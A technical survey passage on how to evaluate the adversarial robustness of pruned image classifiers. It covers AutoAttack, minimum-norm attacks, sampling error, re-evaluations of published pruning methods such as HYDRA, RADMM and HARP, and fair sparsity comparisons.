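The denominator has to change because, if the target were the class with the third-highest logit, the old denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would be stuck at −1. The targeted attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases. It is also the most dependable of the four attacks. The robust accuracy it gave was never more than 12 points above that of the best attack, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points above.

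The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB searches for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat, finds the nearest point on it, and moves towards that point while staying close to the original image. The attack succeeds if the resulting image is within the limit. AutoAttack again tries nine target classes, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet.

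The last is the Square attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019, *Square Attack*), which uses no gradients and so is unaffected by gradient masking. It changes a square patch at a random position, keeps the change if the loss, computed from the network's output, rises, and repeats with smaller patches as it goes on. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries (runs of the network) per image. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB left robust accuracy at 79.3%, the same as clean accuracy, while Square reduced it to 20.4%.

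### Counting the worst case for each image

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. To save time, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images for which every earlier attack failed. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 test images, 850 of which the network classifies correctly before any attack.

| Attack | Images fooled if run alone | Images still standing at its turn | Newly fooled | Survivors |
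|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 300 | 850 | 300 | 550 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 340 | 550 | 50 | 500 |
| FAB | 330 | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Square | 200 | 495 | 5 | 490 |

Robust accuracy is 49.0%, because the model still classifies 490 of the 1,000 images correctly under all four attacks. The strongest attack alone would have given 51.0%, and averaging the four scores would have given 55.8%. Averaging makes no sense here, since an attacker needs only one method that works. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

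In practice, the combined score can also be about two points lower than the score under the strongest single attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested scored 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% under four individual attacks, but only 29.4% under the combination. The second and third attacks had similar scores but evidently succeeded on partly different images.

### Which attacks the pruning papers used

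Piras and colleagues (2024) surveyed how the developers of 26 adversarial pruning methods had tested them. They write that 9 methods were tested with AutoAttack but mark 10 in the accompanying table, probably because two of the ten, Robust Bird and Flying Bird, come from the same paper. The ten also include HYDRA, HARP, MAD, PwoA and TwinRep. Of the methods not tested with AutoAttack, RADMM dates from 2019, before the attack existed, but few of the others are that old.

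Evaluations of the remaining 16 methods relied mainly on PGD. Eight used PGD alone, and four added only the fast gradient sign method. This second attack gave little extra assurance because it takes a single step along the gradient and so shares most of PGD's weaknesses.

Three methods were tested using PGD with fewer than the ten steps that Piras and colleagues treat as a bare minimum. Their audit lists the number of steps as unspecified for two more. Li, Wang and colleagues, who proposed one of these, reported results under twenty-step PGD, so the audit is not entirely reliable on this point. An AutoAttack mark in the audit also does not mean that a paper's main results used that attack. HYDRA has the mark, but its main comparison with magnitude pruning used PGD.

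HYDRA was the only paper to test its method at several perturbation sizes, running PGD separately at each one. For the other 25 methods, no published evidence shows whether robustness declines gradually or collapses just beyond the usual perturbation limit.

### Getting a whole curve from one run

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against perturbation size. Suppose one pruned network scores 45% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255, while another scores 44% and 30%. A test at 8/255 alone would rank the first network higher, although the second is much more robust to larger perturbations.

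PGD and AutoAttack need a separate run for every point on the curve, because each run has a fixed limit. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. If d_i is the size of that change for image i, and d_i = 0 for an image that the network already gets wrong, then for n images

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i > \epsilon}{n}$$

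If five images have distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 (all divided by 255), robust accuracy is 80% with no perturbation, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255, 20% at 12/255 and 0% at 16/255. The same five distances also determine robust accuracy at every other perturbation size.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced an attack of this kind, FMN. It alternates between two updates:

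1. Adjust the limit. If the current image fools the network, reduce ε by a small fraction γ. If it does not, but an earlier one did, increase ε by the same fraction. Before the first success, estimate the distance to the boundary from the correct class's lead and the slope of that lead.
2. Adjust the image. Take a step that shrinks the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, then pull the image back inside the new limit.

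With ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.05, a success lowers the limit to 7.6/255. The image soon moves back and forth across the boundary, then settles close to it because γ and the step size both shrink over time. FMN returns the smallest successful change it has found, which may not be the smallest possible, so the curve is also an upper bound.

FMN's results depend on its settings. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) combined three losses with different ways of choosing each step to make 12 configurations. For each configuration and network, they tried 32 groups of settings, using a statistical model to predict which would work best, and kept the group with the smallest median distance. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the best tuned configuration gave robust accuracies 2.1 to 3.9 points lower than untuned FMN. An untuned curve can therefore overstate robustness by more than many of the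 gains that pruning papers report.

HO-FMN also did better than APGD on seven of the nine networks, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. This does not show that it is stronger than AutoAttack, because Mura and colleagues compared the best of three tuned HO-FMN configurations with untargeted APGD without random starts. They left out targeted APGD, the strongest part of AutoAttack.

Once tuned, HO-FMN attacked 128 images in about 5 seconds, while APGD needed 15 to 16 seconds of repeated runs to find its best distances, which were slightly larger. But tuning a single configuration took 263 seconds, so the search is worthwhile only when a researcher attacks many images or wants the whole curve.

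### Where AutoAttack can still mislead

AutoAttack has fixed settings, so an adaptive attack, designed around how a particular defence works, can sometimes outperform it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed for this in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks by AutoAttack and also shows any lower score that another attack achieves. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness.

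RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence for which standard attacks are unreliable: networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Ordinary pruned networks don't belong to any of these groups. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in the RobustBench paper, accuracy under the best known attack was only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore seems to give close to the best available estimate of robust accuracy for networks whose robustness comes from adversarial training.

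AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, as it did for the k-winners-take-all defence. The defence's inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Square had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, which suggested gradient masking, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square again with 30 random starts instead of one. Robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks, which is more than 20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

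The warning is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a network masks its gradients. On MNIST, Square was the strongest single attack even against the well-tested network of Mądry and colleagues. It reduced the network's accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for either version of APGD.

An attack's implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 queries per image. They scored each implementation by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve from all the attacks combined. A score of 100% means the implementation always found the smallest known change, and 0% means it found nothing useful.

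Two papers that both report using APGD may have run attacks of very different strength, because implementations differ. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on the change to each pixel value, the original APGD code scored 97.5%, while the version in a popular library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, scored 77.5%. With a limit on the sum of all changes, the scores were 90.9% and about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the library's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed queries before the attack could try smaller perturbations. The low scores therefore partly reflect the query limit, and the gap might shrink if more queries were allowed. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97% for another library's version, which used the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy.

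Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, several of which made attacks crash. A poor default setting is harder to notice than a crash because it produces a believable robustness estimate that is too high. Many implementations also return the last image they tried, even if an earlier one was better.

Their ranking also offers another way to draw a curve, which is to run targeted APGD repeatedly to find the smallest perturbation limit at which it succeeds. This method came first on CIFAR-10 with 97.6%, and untuned FMN was not in the top five. FMN did much better on ImageNet, scoring 98.2%. Repeated APGD is slower but is a useful check on FMN, especially because two of FMN's inventors, Pintor and Biggio, also worked on HO-FMN, AttackBench and the pruning survey.

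AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, so researchers may be tempted to leave parts out. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) tested which parts matter, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks, three with adversarial training and one with k-winners-take-all. The table gives the percentage of images for which AutoAttack, run without random starts, had found an adversarial example by the end of each stage.

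| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | + targeted APGD | + FAB | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-18, k-winners-take-all | 64.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 86.5 |

On the three adversarially trained networks, the last two attacks fooled the networks on at most one more image in a thousand. They took up more than three-quarters of the running time. On the WideResNet, they increased it from 556 to 2,449 seconds. On the fourth network, Square added almost 11 percentage points. Melis and colleagues recommend the first two attacks for standard robust networks and the full set for networks suspected of gradient masking.

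This advice has not been tested on adversarial pruning. Melis and colleagues did not include a pruned network in their study. They call their fourth network sparse, but k-winners-take-all makes its activations sparse without removing any weights. Researchers also cannot know in advance whether a new pruning method masks gradients. The shorter version is reasonable for choosing settings during development, but a published claim needs all four attacks.

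### A recommended setup

For a comparison of pruned CIFAR-10 networks, the evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Attack every pruned network directly, with its final mask and weights, and attack the dense network in the same way. Adversarial examples made for the dense network are not an adequate test of the pruned one.
2. Run the complete standard version of AutoAttack, from its designers' code, at 8/255 on all 10,000 test images. With only 1,000 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 points for 10,000.
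3. Report how many images survive each of the four attacks, along with the software version and any changed settings.
4. Tune HO-FMN separately for each network, on images outside the final test, and plot the curve from zero up to the size at which robust accuracy reaches zero. If HO-FMN fools an image within 8/255 that AutoAttack missed, count that image as not robust.
5. If AutoAttack gives a warning, run Square again with more random starts and look for an adaptive attack.

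A failed attack often leaves signs in its results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic checks for these signs and a procedure for fixing the causes, tried on more than 15 models. Several other signs can be detected without special software.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Square fools images that the gradient-based attacks missed | Masked gradients | Add random starts to Square, then try an adaptive attack |
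| Robust accuracy is much higher under cross-entropy than under DLR | Saturated loss | Use DLR, or divide the logits by a constant |
| More steps or random starts keep lowering robust accuracy | The attack stopped too early | Increase both until the score settles |
| Robust accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the perturbation | Faulty code or masked gradients | Try another implementation, then Square |
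| Robust accuracy rises when the limit increases | The attack fails at the larger limit | Reuse the successful changes from the smaller limit |

A perfect attack would never produce the last two symptoms. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker could replace the whole image, so no network should keep any robust accuracy. Every change that fits within 8/255 also fits within 12/255, so a larger limit can never raise a network's robust accuracy.

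## Measuring how far published robustness was overstated

PGD scores are upper limits on robustness, so a stronger attack should give lower figures than those published for adversarial pruning. The ranking of methods changes only if some scores fall more than others.

*Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss for HYDRA, RADMM and adversarially trained model compression (ATMC). *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) introduced ATMC, which minimises the adversarial loss under a single limit on the network's size. It combines pruning with factorisation, which replaces a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The 2019 paper claimed that networks stay robust even at very high compression.

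### Three methods under AutoAttack

For each method, Piras and colleagues pruned two networks to 90% and 95% sparsity, which gave twelve pruned networks. They attacked each one on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an extended version of AutoAttack, which adds untargeted DLR and FAB attacks to the standard four and uses more random starts. They took the published score from the original paper. Where the paper had none for that network and sparsity, they used the score the method's own code gave after training.

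| Method | Network | Sparsity | Published | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC | ResNet-34 | 90% | 43.78 | 38.20 | 5.58 |
| ATMC | ResNet-34 | 95% | 43.24 | 36.30 | 6.94 |
| ATMC | ResNet-18 | 90% | 41.83 | 36.90 | 4.93 |
| ATMC | ResNet-18 | 95% | 42.75 | 35.70 | 7.05 |
| RADMM | ResNet-18 | 90% | 43.37 | 44.07 | −0.70 |
| RADMM | ResNet-18 | 95% | 44.17 | 43.00 | 1.17 |
| RADMM | VGG-16 | 90% | 43.56 | 40.50 | 3.06 |
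| RADMM | VGG-16 | 95% | 43.96 | 38.20 | 5.76 |
| HYDRA | Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 90% | 55.20 | 52.80 | 2.40 |
| HYDRA | Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 95% | 54.20 | 50.90 | 3.30 |
| HYDRA | VGG-16 | 90% | 49.50 | 46.70 | 2.80 |
| HYDRA | VGG-16 | 95% | 48.70 | 45.10 | 3.60 |

The last column is the published score minus the AutoAttack score. In two rows it differs from the drop that Piras and colleagues printed. For ATMC's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, they printed 2.23 points, but the scores differ by 4.93. For RADMM's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, they printed 3.60, but the scores differ by 3.06. The first error matters because the paper's text repeats 2.23 as ATMC's smallest drop, although ATMC lost about five to seven points on every network.

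Eleven of the twelve scores fell, and the average drop was 3.8 points. HYDRA's drops were moderate and fairly even, while RADMM's ranged from zero to almost six points.

The drop was also larger at 95% sparsity than at 90% in all six pairs. If sparsity made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 64 times, although the pairs share images and methods and so are not fully independent. The published scores showed little loss of robust accuracy from the extra pruning, and for three of the six networks they were higher at 95% sparsity than at 90%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower at 95% for all six, by 1.1 to 2.3 points.

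### Sampling error

A score from 1,000 images is an estimate of the score on all possible test images. If the true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.45 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) = 0.0157, or about 1.6 percentage points. For the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, it is about 0.5 points. Roughly 95% of random samples give a score within two standard errors of the true value, so the margin is about 3.1 points either way for 1,000 images and 1 point for 10,000.

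Ten of the twelve drops exceed one standard error, but only seven exceed two: all four for ATMC, both for HYDRA at 95% sparsity, and the one for RADMM's VGG-16 at 95%. The drop for RADMM's VGG-16 at 90% is just under two standard errors. Taken individually, HYDRA's drops of 2.4 and 2.8 points at 90% could be partly or wholly due to the choice of images.

The seven drops are also not independent, because all twelve networks were tested on the same 1,000 images. An unusually difficult set would have lowered every score. In a separate analysis, Piras and colleagues recorded how each network classified all 10,000 unaltered test images. Every network's clean accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the 1,000 images than on the full set, so the sample was slightly easy. If it was also easy under attack, which is likely but not certain, the true drops are a little larger than the table shows.

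Some evaluations still use small samples. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes running AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network. A sample of that size is large enough to reveal a defence that fails badly, but too small to confirm a lead of two percentage points.

### What else changed between the two scores

RADMM's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity scored 0.7 points higher under AutoAttack than its published figure. A stronger attack can't explain a higher score, so the images, the weights or both must have differed. No whole number of images out of 1,000 gives the figure of 44.07%, so it is either a misprint or the result of a test on a different number of images.

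The evidence that the weights differed is clearer for RADMM's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity. The published clean accuracy is 77.19%, but the network that Piras and colleagues analysed classified only 74.88% of the full test set correctly. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so one network should get the same score each time it is tested on the same images. Unless the published figure came from a smaller test, the two scores belong to different networks, in which case some of the 3.06-point drop in robust accuracy may not be due to the attack.

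HYDRA's rows are much more trustworthy. On the full test set, clean accuracy is within 0.05 points of the published figure for all four networks, which suggests that Piras and colleagues tested the original saved networks. Their robust accuracy for VGG-16 at 95% sparsity, 45.1%, is also close to the 44.8% under AutoAttack that Sehwag and colleagues had reported in an appendix to the HYDRA paper.

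### The 2024 survey's comparison

For a broader comparison in their 2024 survey, Piras and colleagues trained and pruned new networks with the published code of several methods. They ran AutoAttack on the whole test set, so sampling error was much smaller. They then looked in the original papers for matching results measured only with PGD. The table shows the ten comparisons for unstructured pruning on CIFAR-10.

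| Method | Network | Sparsity, published / retested | PGD, published | AutoAttack, retested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | ResNet-18 | 93.75% / 90% | 47.00 | 43.68 | 3.32 |
| RADMM | VGG-16 | 93.75% / 90% | 45.00 | 39.92 | 5.08 |
| Robust Bird | ResNet-18 | 90% / 90% | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |
| Robust Bird | ResNet-18 | 95% / 95% | 47.53 | 44.60 | 2.93 |
| Robust Bird | VGG-16 | 90% / 90% | 47.09 | 41.62 | 5.47 |
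| TwinRep | ResNet-18 | 90% / 90% | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.37 |
| TwinRep | ResNet-18 | 95% / 95% | 47.10 | 41.47 | 5.63 |
| Flying Bird | ResNet-18 | 90% / 90% | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
| Flying Bird | ResNet-18 | 95% / 95% | 49.62 | 46.10 | 3.52 |
| Flying Bird | VGG-16 | 90% / 90% | 48.45 | 43.95 | 4.50 |

Seven more comparisons, for structured pruning with RADMM and TwinRep, gave differences of 1.7 to 3.3 points. The average over all 17 comparisons is 3.9 points, almost the same as in 2023. The survey misprints three differences. The difference for Flying Bird's ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity should be 3.52 instead of 3.32, the one for Robust Bird's VGG-16 should be 5.47 instead of 5.74, and one for RADMM's structured pruning is off by 0.01.

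In four of RADMM's comparisons, two of them for structured pruning, the published result is at 93.75% sparsity and the new one is at 90%. The new networks kept 60% more weights, which should have given them an advantage, yet they scored lower. The drop from the published scores would probably have been larger at equal sparsity.

Retraining is a more serious problem because it can change a score as much as the attack can. Under AutoAttack, HYDRA's VGG-16 at 95% sparsity scored 45.1% in 2023, 42.6% in the 2024 survey and 40.8% in the 2025 paper on S2AP, in which Piras and colleagues retrained it as a baseline. These scores span more than 4 points, while the 2023 re-evaluation found a drop of 3.6 points for the same method, architecture and sparsity. Training data explains part of the spread. HYDRA's designers had used 500,000 additional images with machine-generated labels, which the survey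 left out to be fair to the other methods. The survey's scores were also below the published results by about 5 points for MAD and about 15 for RST. The survey treats these gaps as failures to reproduce the methods.

The published scores for Robust Bird and Flying Bird come from each network's best checkpoint. Chen and colleagues found that Flying Bird's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity had lost 2.9 points by the end of training. If the survey's figure comes from the end of training, overfitting could account for more than half of the 4.5-point difference.

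The survey's differences are therefore a fair guide to how much to discount a published PGD score, but they don't isolate the effect of the attack.

### Testing one saved network with both attacks

A cleaner test needs no retraining. A researcher runs PGD and AutoAttack on the saved pruned network, using the same images and perturbation limit, then repeats both attacks on the dense network it came from. Only the change of attack can then explain a drop in robust accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack, and comparing the two networks' drops shows whether pruning has anything to do with it.

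This design also reduces sampling error. Suppose AutoAttack succeeds on every image where PGD succeeds, plus another 3% of the test set. The drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is then a proportion of the n test images, with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97 / n). That is about 0.5 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.2 for 10,000, roughly a third of the standard error of either score.

Sehwag and colleagues ran this test on HYDRA's VGG-16. The dense network's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, from 51.9% under PGD to 48.3% under AutoAttack. At 95% sparsity, it fell by 3.9 points, from 48.7% to 44.8% (their text says 3.7). PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of both networks by nearly the same amount. The pruned network retained 94% of the dense network's robustness under PGD and 93% under AutoAttack. In this case, the claim that pruning reduced robustness only slightly still held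 under the stronger attack, even though both networks scored lower.

Chen and colleagues' claim that sparsity improves robustness held up less well. Under twenty-step PGD, Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity led the dense ResNet-18 by 0.6 points when each was at its best point in training. Under AutoAttack, it trailed by 0.35 points, scoring 47.06% to the dense network's 47.41%. Each score has a standard error of 0.5 points, so neither difference means much. At the end of training, Flying Bird+ led by 3.9 points under PGD and still led by 2.5 under AutoAttack.

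In the most extensive test of this kind, the HARP paper, Zhao and Wressnegger attacked networks pruned by four methods, and their dense counterparts, with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack on all the test images. One method, BCS-P, prunes during training and repeatedly samples which connections to keep. The scores below are for ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

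| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 53.21 | 49.48 | 57.12 | 42.08 |
| RADMM | 41.34 | 36.69 | 40.92 | 32.95 |
| HYDRA | 46.60 | 41.99 | 49.10 | 40.68 |
| BCS-P | 44.69 | 41.54 | 50.66 | 43.20 |
| HARP | 50.25 | 45.53 | 57.80 | 36.42 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered every score by 3 to 5 points and left the order unchanged. With standard adversarial training, the drops ranged only from 4.7 to 5.1 points across all five networks. With MART, another training variant, HARP stayed first but the order below it changed. HYDRA led BCS-P by 2.2 points under PGD and trailed it by 1.2 under AutoAttack.

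On SVHN, the same comparison gave a different ranking. HARP led BCS-P by 7.1 points under PGD but trailed it by 6.8 under AutoAttack, which also put HARP behind HYDRA. HARP's retained robustness fell from 101% under PGD to 87% under AutoAttack, while BCS-P's rose from 89% to 103%. A reader who saw only the PGD scores would conclude that HARP had removed 99% of the weights without losing robustness and that BCS-P had lost some.

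HARP's scores on SVHN vary between runs, but the reported spread of 2.4 points under AutoAttack is far too small to explain a 21-point drop. The likely cause is that ten-step PGD stopped too early. Zhao and Wressnegger also ran APGD on the cross-entropy loss with 50 steps and five restarts, and this attack alone lowered HARP's score by 14 points and the dense network's by 11.5. The dense network was already much less robust than its PGD score indicated, and pruning with HARP widened the gap. The problem seems specific to this architecture. HARP's VGG-16, trained in the same way on SVHN, lost 8.8 points, close to the dense VGG-16's 8.3, and still ranked first.

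The effect was milder on ImageNet. At 99% sparsity, HARP's lead over HYDRA shrank from 2.4 points under PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack.

A PGD ranking is most likely to hold when the methods are several points apart and their dense networks lose about as much as the pruned ones. Neither condition is enough alone, as HARP's seven-point lead on SVHN shows. PGD scores alone can't show whether a method is an exception, so a paper that claims a lead should report results under both attacks for every pruned network and its dense parent.

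### Images near the decision boundary

Two networks with similar robust accuracy may fail on different images, so Piras and colleagues also examined which images a network classifies differently after pruning. They sorted all 10,000 unaltered images into four groups, according to whether only the dense network, only the pruned network, both or neither classified the image correctly.

For HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, the unpruned and pruned networks were both right on 7,912 images and both wrong on 1,585. Pruning introduced errors on 360 images and corrected errors on 143. Clean accuracy therefore fell by 2.2 points, a net loss of 217 images, but the result changed on 503 images, more than twice as many. Across the twelve networks, between 4.7% and 10% of images changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

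Piras and colleagues suspected that these images lay close to the dense network's decision boundary. To test this, they used FMN to estimate the smallest change that would push each image across the boundary. For images that the dense network already got wrong, this meant the smallest change that would move the image out of the wrongly predicted class.

They then compared the groups using the AUC, which is the probability that a random image that only the dense network classified correctly lies closer to the boundary than a random image that both networks classified correctly. It would be 0.5 if distance were unrelated to the errors that pruning introduced. It was between 0.89 and 0.96 for all twelve networks, so the images that a network misclassifies because of pruning are mostly ones that it had barely classified correctly before.

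Distance predicted less well which errors pruning would correct, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.80. Many images that the dense network had narrowly misclassified were still misclassified after pruning.

Piras and colleagues suggest weighting training images by their distance from the boundary, but they did not try this. The pattern they found may also not be specific to pruning, because almost any small change to a network will affect the images nearest the boundary first. Retraining the dense network with a different random seed might produce a similar pattern, but they did not run this control.

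The result also explains lost clean accuracy better than lost robustness. Before pruning, an attack at 8/255 probably already succeeded on an image very close to the boundary, so misclassifying that image afterwards lowers clean accuracy without changing robust accuracy. Robust accuracy falls when pruning brings the boundary within 8/255 of an image that was previously just outside that distance. Finding those images would require measuring distances on the pruned network too and comparing each image's distance with its distance on the dense network.

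## Comparing methods at the same sparsity

Even when pruning methods face the same attack, one can have an unfair advantage if it keeps more weights than the others. The risk is greatest at high sparsity, where a small difference in sparsity makes a large relative difference in the number of weights kept. The CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 has 11,164,352 weights in its convolutional and final layers. It keeps 111,644 of them at 99% sparsity and 167,465, or 50% more, at 98.5%.

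### What has to match

Two papers can both report 99% sparsity when the figure covers different layers in each. ResNet-18 has three small shortcut layers, which carry a signal past the main layers and hold 172,032 weights in total. If one researcher prunes every layer to 99% sparsity and another does the same to every layer except the shortcuts, the second network keeps 281,955 weights, two and a half times as many as the first. Its overall sparsity is 97.5%, although the layers that were pruned are 99% sparse.

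Pruning filters causes a larger discrepancy. Each filter produces one channel of a layer's output, and every filter in the next layer has weights for that channel. Removing a filter therefore makes those weights useless too. If a fraction f of the filters remains in every layer, only about f² of the weights are still in use.

| Filters removed from each layer | Weights still in use | Equivalent sparsity in single weights |
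|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 25% | 75% |
| 75% | about 6% | 94% |
| 90% | about 1% | 99% |

In structured pruning, removing about 68% of the filters is enough to remove 90% of the weights. A paper that reports 90% structured sparsity should therefore state whether the figure refers to weights or filters.

Networks with the same number of weights can also need different amounts of computation. A convolutional layer uses each weight once for every position in its output. These outputs shrink from layer to layer, so a weight in an early layer is used in more multiplications than one in a late layer. In a standard VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the first four convolutional layers have under 2% of the convolutional weights but do 31% of the multiplications. Removing 90% of the weights from every layer leaves 10% of the multiplications. Keeping those four layers whole and pruning the other nine harder to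 reach the same 90% sparsity leaves about 37%. HARP and Flying Bird prune a different share of each layer, so they could need more computation than HYDRA or RADMM at the same sparsity.

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to speed, because ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, therefore measure throughput, the rate at which the pruned network processes images. They test robustness to common image corruptions instead of attacks, but throughput could be measured the same way for adversarial pruning.

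An ensemble of pruned networks should be compared with a single network that stores the same number of weights. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, prune one dense network in several ways, each using a different score for weight importance, and average the sub-models' outputs. They report up to 1.86 times faster inference, partly because the system runs extra sub-models only when needed. However, a device must still store all of them. Two sub-models at 90% sparsity can together hold 20% of the dense network's weights, in which case the fair comparison is with a single network at 80% sparsity.

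These problems suggest five rules for a comparison:

1. Count the weights in all convolutional and fully connected layers, including any that the method leaves unpruned, and report the number kept as well as the percentage.
2. Count them in the final saved network. Zhao and Wressnegger enforce HARP's target through a penalty, so the result needs checking. Faulty fine-tuning code can also bring removed weights back.
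3. For structured pruning, delete the removed filters and the weights that read their outputs, then count what is left.
4. Report the multiplications per image, and measure the speed if the paper claims a faster network.
5. Run every method at the same target. A published score at 93.75% sparsity is no substitute for one at 90% or 95%.

### The design of the benchmark

Researchers had usually compared a new method with only a few leading ones under equal conditions. For the benchmark in their 2024 survey, Piras and colleagues ran the published code of as many methods as they could and tested all the resulting networks in the same way.

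| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10 and SVHN |
| Architectures | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 |
| Sparsity for single weights | 90%, 95% and 99% |
| Sparsity for filters | 50%, 75% and 90% |
| Main attack | AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set |
| Robustness curves | FMN, tuned for each network with HO-FMN |

They chose these datasets and architectures because they were the most common in the papers and the best fit for the available code. The sparsities for filter pruning are lower because networks tolerate structured pruning less well.

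The survey's text mentions 11 available implementations, but its result tables include only ten methods. All ten can remove single weights, and four (RADMM, HARP, PwoA and TwinRep) can also remove filters. That makes 14 pruned networks for each of 12 combinations of dataset, architecture and sparsity level, or 168 in total. Fourteen results, all on SVHN, are blank, so the tables contain 154 pairs of clean and robust accuracy.

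Piras and colleagues had code for two more methods, SR-GKP and BCS-P, but left them out because they could not fix the code's bugs or extend it to the chosen networks. The omission does not reflect how well the methods prune, and it matters because BCS-P had beaten HARP by 6.8 points under AutoAttack in one of Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on SVHN.

The benchmark holds the data, architecture, nominal sparsity and attack fixed, but not the training, since most methods start from their own dense network and follow their own recipe. Piras and colleagues report no multiplication counts, so their results don't show how much extra computation an uneven allocation requires.

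### Results for single weights

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the lowest and highest sparsities.

| Method | ResNet-18, 90% | ResNet-18, 99% | VGG-16, 90% | VGG-16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird | 46.49 | 42.02 | 43.95 | 40.49 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 45.50 | 42.83 | 42.02 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.95 | 30.49 | 15.43 |
| RADMM | 43.68 | 37.21 | 39.92 | 31.30 |
| Robust Bird | 43.35 | 37.08 | 41.62 | 37.46 |
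| HYDRA | 43.34 | 38.80 | 43.81 | 35.56 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 36.10 | 41.84 | 38.49 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues' method | 41.31 | 31.37 | 39.26 | 31.24 |
| MAD | 41.10 | 29.26 | 39.80 | 25.90 |
| RST | 14.31 | 15.16 | 26.99 | 14.80 |

Flying Bird has the highest robust accuracy at 90% and 95% sparsity on both architectures, and HARP has the highest at 99%. Only these two methods keep robust accuracy above 40% at 99% sparsity. Piras and colleagues write that the two consistently outperform the rest, which slightly overstates HARP's results. On VGG-16, HYDRA beat HARP by one point at 90% sparsity, and at 95% HARP came fourth with 41.21%, behind Flying Bird (44.47%), HYDRA (42.61%) and Robust Bird (41.80%).

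The choice of method matters much more at 99% sparsity than at 90%. On ResNet-18, the first seven methods in the table are within 3.6 points of each other at 90% but spread over 16.6 points at 99%.

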